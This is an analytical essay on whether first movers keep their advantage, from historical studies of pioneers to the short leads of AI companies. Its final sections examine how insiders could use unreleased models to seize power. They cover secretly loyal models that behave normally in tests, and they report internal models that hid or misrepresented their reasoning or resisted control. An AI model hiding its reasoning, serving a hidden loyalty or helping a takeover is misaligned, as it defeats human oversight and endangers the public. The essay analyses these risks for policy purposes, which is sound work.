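Only four of the 36 pioneers still led their categories: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, Bell in telephones and RCA in colour television. In categories that began after the Second World War, a pioneer typically led for five years. Leaving out failures makes pioneers look much more successful, since the survivors had an average market share of 19%, nearly double the average for all pioneers.

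These figures are the closest thing to a base rate, but they have several weaknesses:

- **Categories.** Golder and Tellis treat 3M as the copier pioneer, because it sold a machine using coated paper before Xerox launched the 914. Lieberman and Montgomery think Xerox pioneered a separate market for plain-paper copiers. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would raise the share that still led from 11% to 14%.
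- **Failure.** A start-up whose owners sell it at a profit can count as a failure. A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47% was too high for this reason.
- **Sample size.** Even if the 36 categories were a random sample, the true share of pioneers that keep the lead could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 25%.
- **Exclusivity.** The first company to sell light beer had no technology that others lacked. Kodak had a digital camera long before anyone sold one, so it wouldn't count as a pioneer for inventing it.

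Golder and Tellis also suggest letting others go first, because early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers and did much better. That comparison is biased, since a company had to win the market to count as an early leader, which leaves out the companies that entered late and failed.

Other studies are more favorable to pioneers. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research on money market funds, which are easy to imitate. There, the first fund in a category averaged 29% of the market and the second 19%. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, compared pioneers with early followers in industrial goods. It reports that pioneers survived more often when the product was a modest improvement, but not when it was really new, as in most of the famous cases.

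Profit is a separate measure from market share. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, found that being first raised profits for about 12 to 14 years and lowered them afterwards, because pioneers ended up with higher costs. Twelve years of higher profits can easily repay the cost of an invention, even if the company doesn't end up dominant.

### How quickly rivals find out

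The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how long their technology stayed private. He found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and that they had duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years.

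*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations, found that ideas spread more slowly. The most common delay before one firm cited another's technology was 4.8 years, compared with 3.3 years for scientific papers. Citations show when others build on an idea, usually some time after they hear of it.

Even a short lead has some value. In the simple model used earlier for EMI, with a 10% discount rate, a company that has a market to itself for one year and then loses all of it captures about 10% of the market's total value. A company with a four-year lead would capture about 33%. The real figures are probably lower, because new markets are usually small at first.

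Leads also seem to have become shorter. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major product innovations, in which the average time before competitors entered the market fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986.

### What managers rely on

In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 research managers in 130 industries to rate how well different methods protected an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial research laboratories in 1994. They asked each laboratory what percentage of its innovations each method had effectively protected.

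| Method | Levin, products (1–7) | Levin, processes (1–7) | Cohen, products | Cohen, processes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Learning by producing | 5.1 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Manufacturing capability | – | – | 46% | 43% |

The two surveys used different scales, so only their rankings can be compared. Managers in both generally thought other methods protected them better than patents. Sales and service scored high, which supports Teece's theory about complementary assets. Secrecy ranked as the least effective way to protect products in the 1987 survey and nearly the most effective in 1994. Companies may have become more secretive, but the change could also come from differences in the surveys' questions and samples.

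Patents work much better in some industries than in others. Levin and colleagues found that drugs were the only industry where most respondents rated product patents above every other method of protecting their gains. Drug makers' average rating was 6.5, compared with 4.7 for medical instruments, 4.5 for semiconductors and 3.4 for computers. The researchers think this is because a court can easily check whether two molecules are identical, but can't so easily decide whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way. The dispute over Kodak's preview patent involved this harder comparison. Polaroid's success with a complicated product was an exception.

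Both surveys collected opinions, and managers may have used the rating scales differently. Levin and colleagues also left out companies without publicly traded securities, and a start-up with no sales force may depend on its patents far more than a large company does. The surveys are old, but nobody seems to have clearly replaced them. Evans (2013), in *An Introduction to Levin, Klevorick, Nelson, and Winter (1987)*, wrote that the economics of innovation "has not advanced much" despite hundreds of studies.

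### The inventor's share of the value

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2005) concluded that American companies kept only a minuscule fraction of the gains from new technology. A version of the paper from the previous year put the figure at about 2.2% of the total value to society between 1948 and 2001. Nordhaus based his estimate on how profits and prices respond to productivity growth. When productivity grows faster, profits rise if companies keep the gains, and prices fall if competition forces them to pass the gains on.

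Nordhaus's estimate has two parts. Innovators initially captured about 7% of the value of an innovation, and their profits then shrank by about 20% a year. For an innovation that benefits society by the same amount every year for ever, at a discount rate r, the share they keep is roughly:

7% × r ÷ (r + 20%)

At a discount rate of 10%, this comes to 2.3%.

This figure is an average over the whole economy, so a few companies may have kept a great deal while thousands kept nothing. It also treats productivity growth as the result of innovation, including growth that came from public research and from ideas nobody tried to charge for.

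An inventor can keep a small share of the gains without losing the market to rivals. If a new machine saves a factory $1 million a year and its maker rents it out at a yearly profit of $50,000, the maker keeps 5% of the value and the customer gets the rest, even if the maker has no competitors. The Xerox 914 probably saved offices far more than Xerox earned from it, yet Xerox stayed dominant for a decade.

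A small share can also be a fortune. If an invention is worth $1 trillion to society, 2.2% of that is $22 billion, enough to make its owners some of the richest people in the world. An inventor deciding whether to go ahead should care more about the amount than the share.

### Three holders that kept the gains

Pilkington, a British glass company, is probably the clearest success. Before the 1950s, makers of high-quality flat glass had to grind and polish both sides of every sheet. In 1952 Alastair Pilkington, an engineer who wasn't from the owning family, had the idea of pouring molten glass onto a bath of molten tin, where it would spread out flat and need no grinding. The company spent about seven years and £7 million on the process, including 14 months in which its production line made no sellable glass, and announced it in 1959.

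Pilkington then licensed the process to its competitors, starting with an American company in 1962. Most of the world's large glass makers eventually paid for it. The contracts also gave Pilkington leverage by limiting where licensees could build factories. In 1994 the US government sued, arguing that the patents had long since expired, and Pilkington agreed to stop enforcing the limits against American companies. The company stayed independent until a Japanese competitor bought it in 2006.

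Bell's telephone business kept its lead for longer. Bell agreed to pay the telegraph company Western Union 20% of Bell's revenue for 17 years to end a patent dispute, according to Golder and Tellis. Western Union left the telephone business. When Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies entered, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. Bell recovered by buying many of the independents and keeping others off its long-distance lines.

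Samsung didn't invent the memory chip, but it was often first with the next generation. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how it earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it had most of the market and little price competition, and spent them on developing the next. Samsung needed a large investment from outside the chip business to build the skills to do this. It led the market for more than 30 years, until SK Hynix passed it in early 2025.

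These companies had several things in common:

- Customers already wanted the product, or quickly found that they did. Pilkington sold the same kind of glass as before, made more cheaply.
- Rivals couldn't copy it cheaply at first, because of patents, manufacturing skill or both.
- The company used its early years to gain something that would last longer, such as Bell's network, Samsung's next chip or Pilkington's licensees.
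- Each could pay for years of work before the gains arrived.

EMI met the first condition and partly met the second, but was slow to meet the third. That gives the list some support, but the three winners were chosen in hindsight, and some companies probably met all three conditions and still lost. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) offer a better test of one of the conditions because they studied losers as well. In high-technology industries with several product generations, entering early helped only the technically strong companies, while weaker pioneers survived less often than companies that waited.

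*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which covers 36 product categories, reports that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where much better technology was available to later entrants. Samsung avoided this problem by replacing its own products.

### Countries that invented less and gained more

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries, too, can gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it first. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve work in almost every industry. These take decades to spread, so other countries have time to catch up with the inventor. Ding thinks the country that trains the largest number of ordinary engineers and technicians to use the technology usually gains the most.

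He compares three periods:

1. **The first industrial revolution.** Britain gained most by spreading machinery through many trades, with the help of a large supply of skilled mechanics. Ding thinks its famous cotton industry mattered less.
2. **The late nineteenth century.** Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain by training mechanical engineers in large numbers and using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories.
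3. **The late twentieth century.** Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that American companies and universities spread computing more widely.

In the mid-1980s, the economic historian Paul David complained that economists had paid comparatively little attention to policies affecting how new technologies come into use.

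Ding argues against an older theory from *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), by the political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson. In their account, a country rises by dominating the newest industries, and the profits help pay for the navy that gives it global reach. A defender of that view could reply that wars and crises can come before decades of productivity growth have added up, so a country ten years ahead in one decisive industry may settle a conflict before its rival has trained enough engineers. Britain's rise also makes the two theories hard to tell apart, because Britain both invented many of the new machines and used them widely.

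Ding's evidence is strongest on long-run economic growth. His explanation of that growth seems more convincing than the older theory, mainly because Japan's lead in electronics didn't bring the result the older theory suggested. But he has only three main cases, and historians already knew who won each of them.

None of this research measures political power. Golder and Tellis counted sales, Nordhaus estimated profits, the surveys recorded managers' opinions, and Ding was mostly explaining economic growth. Power in Emerson's sense is other people's dependence, which may not show up in these figures. The owner of the only desalination plant on a dry island might keep 1% of the water's value and still be able to decide an election by threatening to cut off the supply. Crisco led its market for most of a century without giving its maker that kind of political power.

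## How much of their lead AI companies have kept

In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, a design for language models that processes all the words in a passage at once instead of one after another. Anyone could read the paper, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, built its GPT models on the design. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, the first chatbot of this kind to reach a mass audience. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public the following March.

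Google had used the transformer in its search engine since 2019, but it was slow to turn it into a separate product. One plausible explanation is the replacement effect, which also gave Kodak a reason to hold on to film. Google earned most of its income from advertising, much of it next to search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. Google may also have been cautious because chatbots often state false things confidently, and a company whose search engine people trusted had more to lose from that than a start-up did. Both explanations predict the same delay, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

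Google recovered, and in November 2025 its Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from more than 50 tests of AI models. EMI had to build a sales and service network when its rivals already had theirs, whereas Google already owned much of what it needed to make large models. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Google controlled more AI computing power than anyone else, mainly because of the chips it designs itself.

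### How long a model stays on top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, becoming the first of 17 models to take the lead from then to June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks.

Leads look shorter than they were when a company replacing its own best model counts as a change of leader. The table combines consecutive leading models from the same company, using Epoch AI's published dates and scores. It leaves out some shorter leads in 2024 and 2025.

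| Company | Leading models | Period | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 – February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June – September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 – March 2025 | 194 |
| OpenAI | o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | June – November 2025 | 161 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November – December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2025 – June 2026 | Over 180, and still leading |

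By these figures, OpenAI held first place for about three-quarters of the time between March 2023 and June 2026, often by a tiny margin. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader. It also recalculates old scores as it adds tests, so a model that leads in hindsight may not have looked like the leader at the time.

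### How far behind the free models are

Customers can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers usually measure how far these models lag behind closed ones, which only their owners can run, by asking how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model.

Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 figure. The 2026 gap was about 8 points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

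The size of the lead depends heavily on the test. The table gives four estimates of how far behind GLM-5.2 is, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers its hacking skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates the gap in general ability using the combined score of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The last row is calculated from Epoch's scores.

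| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated attacks on a whole network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch's index | Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher | 7 months |

AISI thinks its network attacks are weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer attacks than tasks. Epoch's score for GLM-5.2 is also uncertain enough that the lag could be much shorter. Still, the attacks are longer and require a model to plan and act over many steps, so a model that matches its rivals on short tasks may fall behind on the attacks.

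It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives newer figures of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026 and 6 to 7 months for hacking skills in October. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened again.

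The time open-weight models took to match earlier closed models also doesn't predict when they will match today's best ones. AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

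Epoch AI found that American companies had built every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. However, the leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese.

### How AI capability spreads

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, publishes both its training methods and its models. According to AI Proem's newsletter article *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, people in the industry say that other Chinese laboratories start from DeepSeek's models and close the remaining gap with further training. This account is second-hand, but it fits the scores on Epoch's index, where the best models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba released between April and June 2026 were within 3.5 points of one another. Similar amounts of computing power could also explain the close scores.

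Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, while the richest companies hire from everyone else. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Xerox's researchers left for companies that would sell their inventions, but a leading AI company can usually turn its researchers' work into products and pay them more.

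Rivals also rediscover methods, and they do it faster once they know that something works, because the inventor has already paid for the experiments that failed and shown which direction to search in. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), several companies released their own within months, some using several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

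The most direct method is distillation, in which a company sends a rival's strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. About 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

The results depend on the size of the model being trained. The table shows the results for smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1.

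| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI expects distilled models to do worse in general use than on well-known tests, and thinks a company still has to train its model by trial and error to get the best reasoning. The leader can also withhold its strongest model from the public so that rivals can't copy it.

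These methods help followers catch up most if they help leaders less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. If distillation made a follower's computing power three times as effective and did nothing for the leader, a tenfold gap would shrink to about 3.3 times. Published methods wouldn't shrink it, because the leader can use them too.

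A follower that learned everything about a new model on its release day would still have to train its own, which Epoch assumes takes about three months. Training time alone could account for most of a four-month lag. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their research costs.

Mansfield's survey found that rivals in older industries learned how a new product worked within about a year. Within a year of GPT-5's release in August 2025, several open-weight models had passed its score on Epoch's index, so rivals in AI matched a product in the time those in older industries took to understand one.

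### What a four-month lead is worth

In the formula used earlier for EMI, a company that has a market to itself for four months and then keeps a tenth of it captures about 13% of the market's total value at a 10% discount rate. The four months contribute about 3 percentage points, and almost all the rest comes from the tenth it keeps afterwards.

The formula treats the lead as a one-time event, but OpenAI beat its own best score three times between February and April 2026. A follower that stays four months behind such a company never sells the best model, no matter how good its copies are.

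Suppose customers who always want the best model account for 30% of a market's profit, and the leader also gets a tenth of the rest. The leader then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the profit for as long as it stays ahead. If the market yields $100 billion a year before research costs, the leader makes $37 billion, while a company with only a tenth of the market's profit makes $10 billion. Staying ahead is therefore worth up to $27 billion a year in extra research, and a company that has to spend more than that would do better to follow.

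Samsung renewed its lead in memory chips for decades, but a company can fail to renew its lead at any release. A company with three releases a year and an 80% chance of keeping first place at each has about a 51% chance of holding it for a full year and a 13% chance of holding it for three (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). Leading also becomes less valuable if fewer customers need the best model. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails may already be happy with last year's model.

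### Revenue and what the companies keep

AI companies' revenue has grown quickly. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from over $5 billion in August 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI was receiving about $2 billion a month in March 2026. These figures come from the companies' own announcements and are unaudited, and the companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. Peterson (2026) uses the figures in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* to ask what the companies would have to earn to be worth what investors paid.

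Much of the money AI companies bring in can go to other companies. Anthropic's accounts for 2025 show an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. About 47% of the revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which took about 16% of those sales in fees. The cloud companies also sell Anthropic its computing power, and some develop competing models. In Teece's terms, they own complementary assets that Anthropic needs. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to infrastructure over about a decade, and must pay roughly 80% of it even if customers buy less than expected.

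Peterson starts from the 2026 funding-round valuations of OpenAI ($852 billion) and Anthropic ($965 billion). He assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years and that the share of revenue left as cash after all costs and investment rises steadily from −10%. He then calculates how much revenue each company would need in year ten to justify its valuation.

| Assumptions | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
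| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount rate 15%, cash margin reaching 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| Discount rate 10%, cash margin reaching 40% | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion | $0.73 trillion |
| As in the first row, but counting only half the value of cash after year ten | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion | $4.56 trillion |

In the first row, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from cash it earns after year ten. The valuations therefore depend much more on each company's position from the late 2030s on than on who has the best model now.

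If people and businesses spend $5 trillion a year on AI software and services in 2036, the two companies would together need about 56% of that spending under the first set of assumptions and 15% under the second. A 15% share looks achievable for two market leaders, but a 40% cash margin would require them to keep prices well above costs for many years.

Peterson found some evidence that prices are already under pressure. On the cloud platform Vercel, customers' use of OpenAI's models nearly doubled from June to July 2026, but the value of that use at published prices grew by only about 15%. This is a one-month change on one platform, and customers may simply have switched to OpenAI's cheaper models.

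The companies could also earn money from what their models help create. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that Ginkgo, a biotechnology company, ran in its automated laboratory. The partners reported a 40% cut in the cost of producing one protein, and Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. Nobody has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share of the sales.

Large revenue doesn't show that either company has dominance or much leverage. A business that can move its work from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google in a few weeks doesn't depend much on any one of them, in Emerson's sense, even if it would struggle if it lost all three.

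### Are the models becoming interchangeable?

Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that AI companies are already losing their lead. They train their models mostly on public text from the internet, which any rival can collect. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. OpenAI used less computing power for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and got a better model by doing more training afterwards. Grogan concludes that large-scale training no longer protects any company's lead, and that leading companies' valuations rose partly because cloud providers invested in them and got the money back as payments for computing.

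Grogan's paper is polemical and overstates how equal the models are. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the same year. It also considers many claims about how cheap R1 was exaggerated, and roughly estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's computing power. That is a large saving, but much smaller than comparing $6 million with the billions that companies spend would suggest. Grogan has a stronger case about ordinary uses, where a model a few months old may be good enough and far cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro at its advertised price.

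The argument for lasting leads rests mostly on computing power. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) classifies it as a generic asset because anyone can rent it, while Epoch AI considers it the biggest factor in which companies can compete for first place. Both can be right because they have different companies in mind. An accounting software company can rent all the computing power it needs, but a company that wants to train the best model in the world needs data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. US export controls also limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Computing power therefore protects the richest companies from poorer ones but gives OpenAI little protection from Google.

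Data may protect the leaders more as their products spread, because records of how customers use a model and where it fails are not open to everyone, unlike public text. Business contracts usually forbid AI companies to train on customers' data by default, which limits this advantage.

Distribution could matter more than either. Hydari and Muzaffar describe what a company gains when customers work through its AI agent, a program that plans tasks and uses other software to complete them. If a lawyer asks an agent to check a contract and the agent uses a specialist legal program, the agent's owner can build the same feature itself, choose a different program, or study which features lawyers use most, all without the legal software company's agreement. But the agent's owner needn't have trained the model it runs on. Google is in a strong position because of its existing users, as are other software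 companies that can rent or download a good model.

If models become interchangeable, the profit may move to people who can check AI's work and take responsibility for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that verification, trustworthy data and insurance against mistakes will become scarce as AI makes other work cheap. An auditor who signs a company's accounts could then switch to a cheaper model and keep the client. The prediction is theoretical and assumes that checking AI's work will remain harder than producing it.

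So far, the evidence suggests that a small group of companies has kept its lead better than any single member has. Epoch AI says this could change because the leaders can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Epoch described the benefit as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" but expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, the leaders could pull away from rivals even without gaining any advantage in computing power.

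## Whether insiders at an AI company would meet the same limits

An AI company that sells its best model has to win customers and keep them while rivals catch up. An insider with access to models or capabilities that outsiders lack might not need customers. Suppose a company builds a program that can break into most banks' computers. If the company sells it as a security test, its profit falls when a rival offers the same thing six months later. But three employees who secretly used it to rob banks in the first week would already have the money by then.

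The three employees are weaker than their company in one respect. They don't own the program or the computers it runs on, and a colleague who notices what they are doing can switch the program off.

### What insiders have now

Insiders have stronger models than the public can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their products. Unnamed sources can exaggerate, but some of the models' results are public. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities behind Lean, a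 language for computer-checked proofs, and its mathematical library said they had verified the proof.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a rough measure of the company's progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives figures for how well its models predict text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for the next word or piece of a word. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.91 for GPT-4, or about 2.5 options if these are natural logarithms. A model at about 0.76, or 2.1 options, began answering long-standing questions in mathematics one after another.

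thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter article by Zvi Mowshowitz, reads OpenAI's chart as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. He also points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and is hard to compare between companies. The chart therefore gives no reliable number of months by which insiders are ahead.

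Some insiders and approved outsiders can also use AI hacking capabilities that ordinary customers can't. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of its Astra model. In November the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding security flaws while staying within authorised targets (Riley 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). The general release that month, GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses more of the riskier requests than its predecessor.

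The restrictions cover a real ability. In an OpenAI test using recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) also reports that no model broke into a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

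Insiders can also use AI to build better AI. Outsiders share some of this advantage, because GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale and OpenAI rates it "High" for its ability to help improve AI systems. But they lack the company's training code, computing power and unreleased next model.

Insiders at an AI company don't all have the same advantages. A researcher who can query an unreleased model may be unable to copy it or change its training. A chief executive may be able to order both, but needs engineers to do the work.

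### Limits that mostly restrain profit

The table shows how the limits that made earlier holders lose their advantage would apply to a company that wants profit and to a few insiders who want power.

| Limit | Company that wants profit | Insiders who want power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals copy the technology | Binds within months | Weakens if they act quickly |
| Missing complementary assets | Binds | Weakens for skilled labour; binds for force, legal authority and computing power |
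| Organisation built for something else | Binds | Mostly disappears |
| Fear of replacing old profits | Binds for some companies | Mostly disappears |
| Rivals' networks | Binds | Mostly disappears |
| The law | Binds | Binds before an attempt; unknown during one |
| Not knowing how to use the technology | Binds | Unknown |

Three of these limits are almost entirely about profit. Kodak had a reason to delay digital cameras because they would replace film, but someone planning to seize power has no comparable business to protect. The closest equivalent is personal wealth. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An employee with valuable shares has a lot to lose from a crime that would wreck the company.

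Working in an organisation built for another product is also much less of an obstacle for insiders at an AI company. Xerox's researchers had to persuade executives, salespeople and factory managers before they could sell a computer. A small group of insiders who plan to use a model themselves don't need to persuade people in those roles.

Insiders don't need customers to prefer their model, so rivals' networks don't hold them back either. If banks, ministries and newspapers already run on the company's model, an insider who can secretly change its behaviour can use the distribution the company spent years building to reach all of them for their own purposes.

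### Copying and speed

Copying takes most of the profit out of a short lead, but someone who needs the technology only once can do a lot in a short time. The insiders' prospects depend largely on whether their lead is longer than the time their plan takes. If they are four months ahead of the people who could stop them, a two-month plan can finish before those people have similar tools. A two-year plan would give those people time to catch up several times over.

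Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. That estimate is based partly on publicly available models. Rivals can't distil a model that a company keeps internal, but they can still hire its staff or find the same methods themselves, so secrecy probably lengthens the lead without making it permanent.

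Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only as a safety measure. This would keep the models away from criminals and hostile states, but it would also widen the gap between insiders and everyone else. Anthropic's spokesperson gave Mills a different reason for caution: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The gap would widen faster if the leading company's AI sped up its research more than its rivals' AI sped up theirs. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and then works s times as fast. After a year, its lead, measured in months of the rivals' progress, would be:

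4 + 12 × (s − 1)

| Relative speed (s) | Lead after one year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 6.4 months |
| 2 | 16 months |

So far, the developers' evidence points to the upper rows. OpenAI's progress in predicting text accelerated steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this in his essay mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Rivals also use AI in their research, so even a large speed-up could leave s close to 1. However, Pachocki says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models, and that a rapid series of fundamental advances could come "as soon as 2027". He has a company to promote, although he made the forecast while arguing for limits on development. Outsiders can't easily check either claim.

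### Replacing the people a coup needs

Would-be rulers have usually depended on other people, even with an overwhelming technical lead. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and several other officials tried to take control of the country. They had tanks in Moscow, but the troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed in three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence. They are writing about future systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

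1. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse.
2. AI systems that can do this work could be loyal to one person, so the people who might refuse would no longer be needed.
3. The loyalty could be secret. An insider who can influence training might produce a model that behaves normally in tests but works for him, and government or military users might then adopt it.
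4. A few people could have sole access to the strongest systems, especially if AI speeds up the company's research.

A plot is much easier to keep secret if AI replaces most of the people it would otherwise need. If each person asked to join has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it, a plot that needs 100 people has about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of staying secret. A plot that needs five people has about a 77% chance.

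A plotter who needs help from 10,000 copies of one model will probably get it from nearly all of them or almost none, because the copies wouldn't behave like independent people. Insiders can also find out in private whether the model will help, whereas sounding out a general could land them in prison.

The plot then depends largely on how the model was trained and who can change it. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most dangerous capabilities. Training a model to refuse strongly hinders an employee who can only ask it questions, but does much less to stop someone who can retrain it.

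Employees have already decided who runs an AI company. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The threat worked because the company couldn't do its research without them. If AI did most of the research, such a threat would matter less, whether employees used it to support a leader or to stop one.

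The main objection is that the plotters would have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on the *AI-enabled coups* post points out that they couldn't easily use people to control the systems at the same time, so a misaligned AI with its own aims could take power for itself. Current models give this objection some support. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some hid or misrepresented their reasoning.

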